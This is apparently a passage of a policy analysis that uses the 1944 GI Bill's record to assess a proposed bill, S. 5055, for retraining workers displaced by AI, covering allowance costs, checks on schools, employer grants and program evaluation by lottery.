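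Roughly $1 billion of the total would not be new spending, because states would have paid many of these workers unemployment insurance anyway, worth about $10,500 each at half pay for 26 weeks. If 100,000 people were eligible but only 25 to 45 percent enrolled, as under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program would cost between $1.4 billion and $3.3 billion. The allowance would cost twice as much for better-paid workers who had earned $84,000.

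The cost to society excludes the allowance, which only moves money from taxpayers to students. It includes two years of lost work, worth $84,000 if the worker could have found a job at her old pay, and $15,000 of teaching. At the usual 7 percent return to schooling, that $99,000 would raise her pay by about $6,900 a year, so she would need more than 14 years to earn it back, longer than many older workers have left to work. If she could have found work only half the time, the lost work would be worth $42,000, and an allowance of 50 percent of her old pay would replace all of it.

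### Checking schools before paying them

The GI Bill's record is clearest on how schools responded. When the government paid schools directly and hardly checked them, thousands opened to collect the money.

Under S. 5055, a training provider would have to be on the approved list under the 2014 workforce law and then apply to the local area. Its application would have to show that its courses would meet standards for completion, employment, pay, cost and consumer protection. This is much more than the 1944 GI Bill required. However, the bill leaves the standards to local areas, and the approved lists already include more than 75,000 programs. Local staff would also be judging figures that the providers had supplied.

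The bill would pay providers directly from the training accounts, so students would have little reason to care about the price. A separate set of grants, for degrees and other credentials in growing fields, would instead require students to pay a third of the cost at the start and another third if they did not finish.

The first payment gives her a reason to avoid an overpriced course, much as the 1952 law did for Korean War veterans. The second could discourage her from leaving if the course turned out to be bad or she found a good job halfway through, because leaving would cost her money while the school lost nothing. The government could instead hold back part of the school's money until the student finished or found work. That would encourage schools to teach well, but also to reject people who might struggle. S. 5055 already lets schools choose which students get these grants.

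The GI Bill's history strongly supports checking a school's results before paying it. It is less clear which check works best, because Congress changed several rules at once in 1952.

### Help that does not depend on college

About 71 percent of the veterans who used the 1944 GI Bill's education and training benefits did something other than college. This is strong evidence that many people want other kinds of training. The evidence that such training raises their pay is weak, because the law's best-supported gains are in college degrees.

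S. 5055 would support partnerships between employers, unions, colleges and others in a single industry, similar to the sectoral programs that have done best in trials. Partnerships would get priority if employers promised to interview, hire, keep or promote the people who finished, but a promised interview helps a worker far less than a job does. For on-the-job training under the GI Bill, the state agency had to find it reasonably certain that the job would exist when the training ended.

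Employers could also get grants under S. 5055 to keep or retrain workers whose jobs AI is changing. Each company would sign an agreement with targets and pay standards, and the government could take back the money if the company broke the agreement. Under the GI Bill, the training allowance went to the trainee, never to the employer.

The harder problem is paying companies to do what they would have done anyway. Suppose a company with 50 clerks would keep 40 without a grant, and a grant of $4,000 for each clerk it keeps persuades it to keep 45. The government pays $180,000 to save five jobs, or $36,000 each, though officials who counted every clerk on the payroll would report 45 jobs saved.

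Kelly's paid service jobs would give people both wages and experience. They could especially suit young workers, since employers in occupations exposed to AI are hiring fewer beginners. But a service job leads to a career only if someone later pays for the work, and many jobs that rely on personal contact, such as care, pay badly.

### Who makes the decisions and who records them

S. 5055 would create an advisory National Workforce Transition Board, with a third of its appointed members from business, a third from labor, and a third from government and education. States, local boards, schools and employers would choose most of the people who get help, so the bill would leave much to local judgment, as the GI Bill did.

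The RAISE US pilots let a few states try different approaches quickly, and failures would be small. But people who lose their jobs in other states would get nothing from them, and GovAI doubts that pilots could grow quickly enough if AI displaced workers faster than earlier technologies did.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions often know which employers are hiring and what they pay, and workers might trust them more than a government office. Under the GI Bill, craft unions shut out many Black carpenters, though some Black union branches won apprenticeships for their members. Union membership is at a historic low, so many office workers would have no union to turn to.

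The main protection against steering, whoever runs a program, is a record of what counselors advised each person to do. Historians still can't say how many Black veterans counselors steered away from college, and Eden's estimates show that spending figures would not have revealed it. S. 5055 would require measures of employment, pay, credentials and job quality, along with results for the priority groups, but its own list does not include race, sex, age or the advice counselors gave. If an office sent laid-off men to electrical apprenticeships and laid-off women to short nursing-assistant courses, its overall job placement rate could be high even though the women ended up with much lower pay.

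S. 5055 would offer states grants to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records, so officials could see whether someone who trained as a medical technician was working as one. But the bill does not require a comparison group, and without one, officials could not tell whether graduates found jobs because of the course.

A lottery would provide that comparison. If a fund had money for 1,000 of 3,000 equally eligible applicants, officials could draw names and later compare the winners' pay with that of the other applicants. This would also leave local officials less room for favoritism. Timing would still be a problem, because government auditors would have to review the program within three years of the law passing. A student who began a two-year course a year after the law passed would only just have graduated by then, and the gains from training often take longer to appear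 or to fade.
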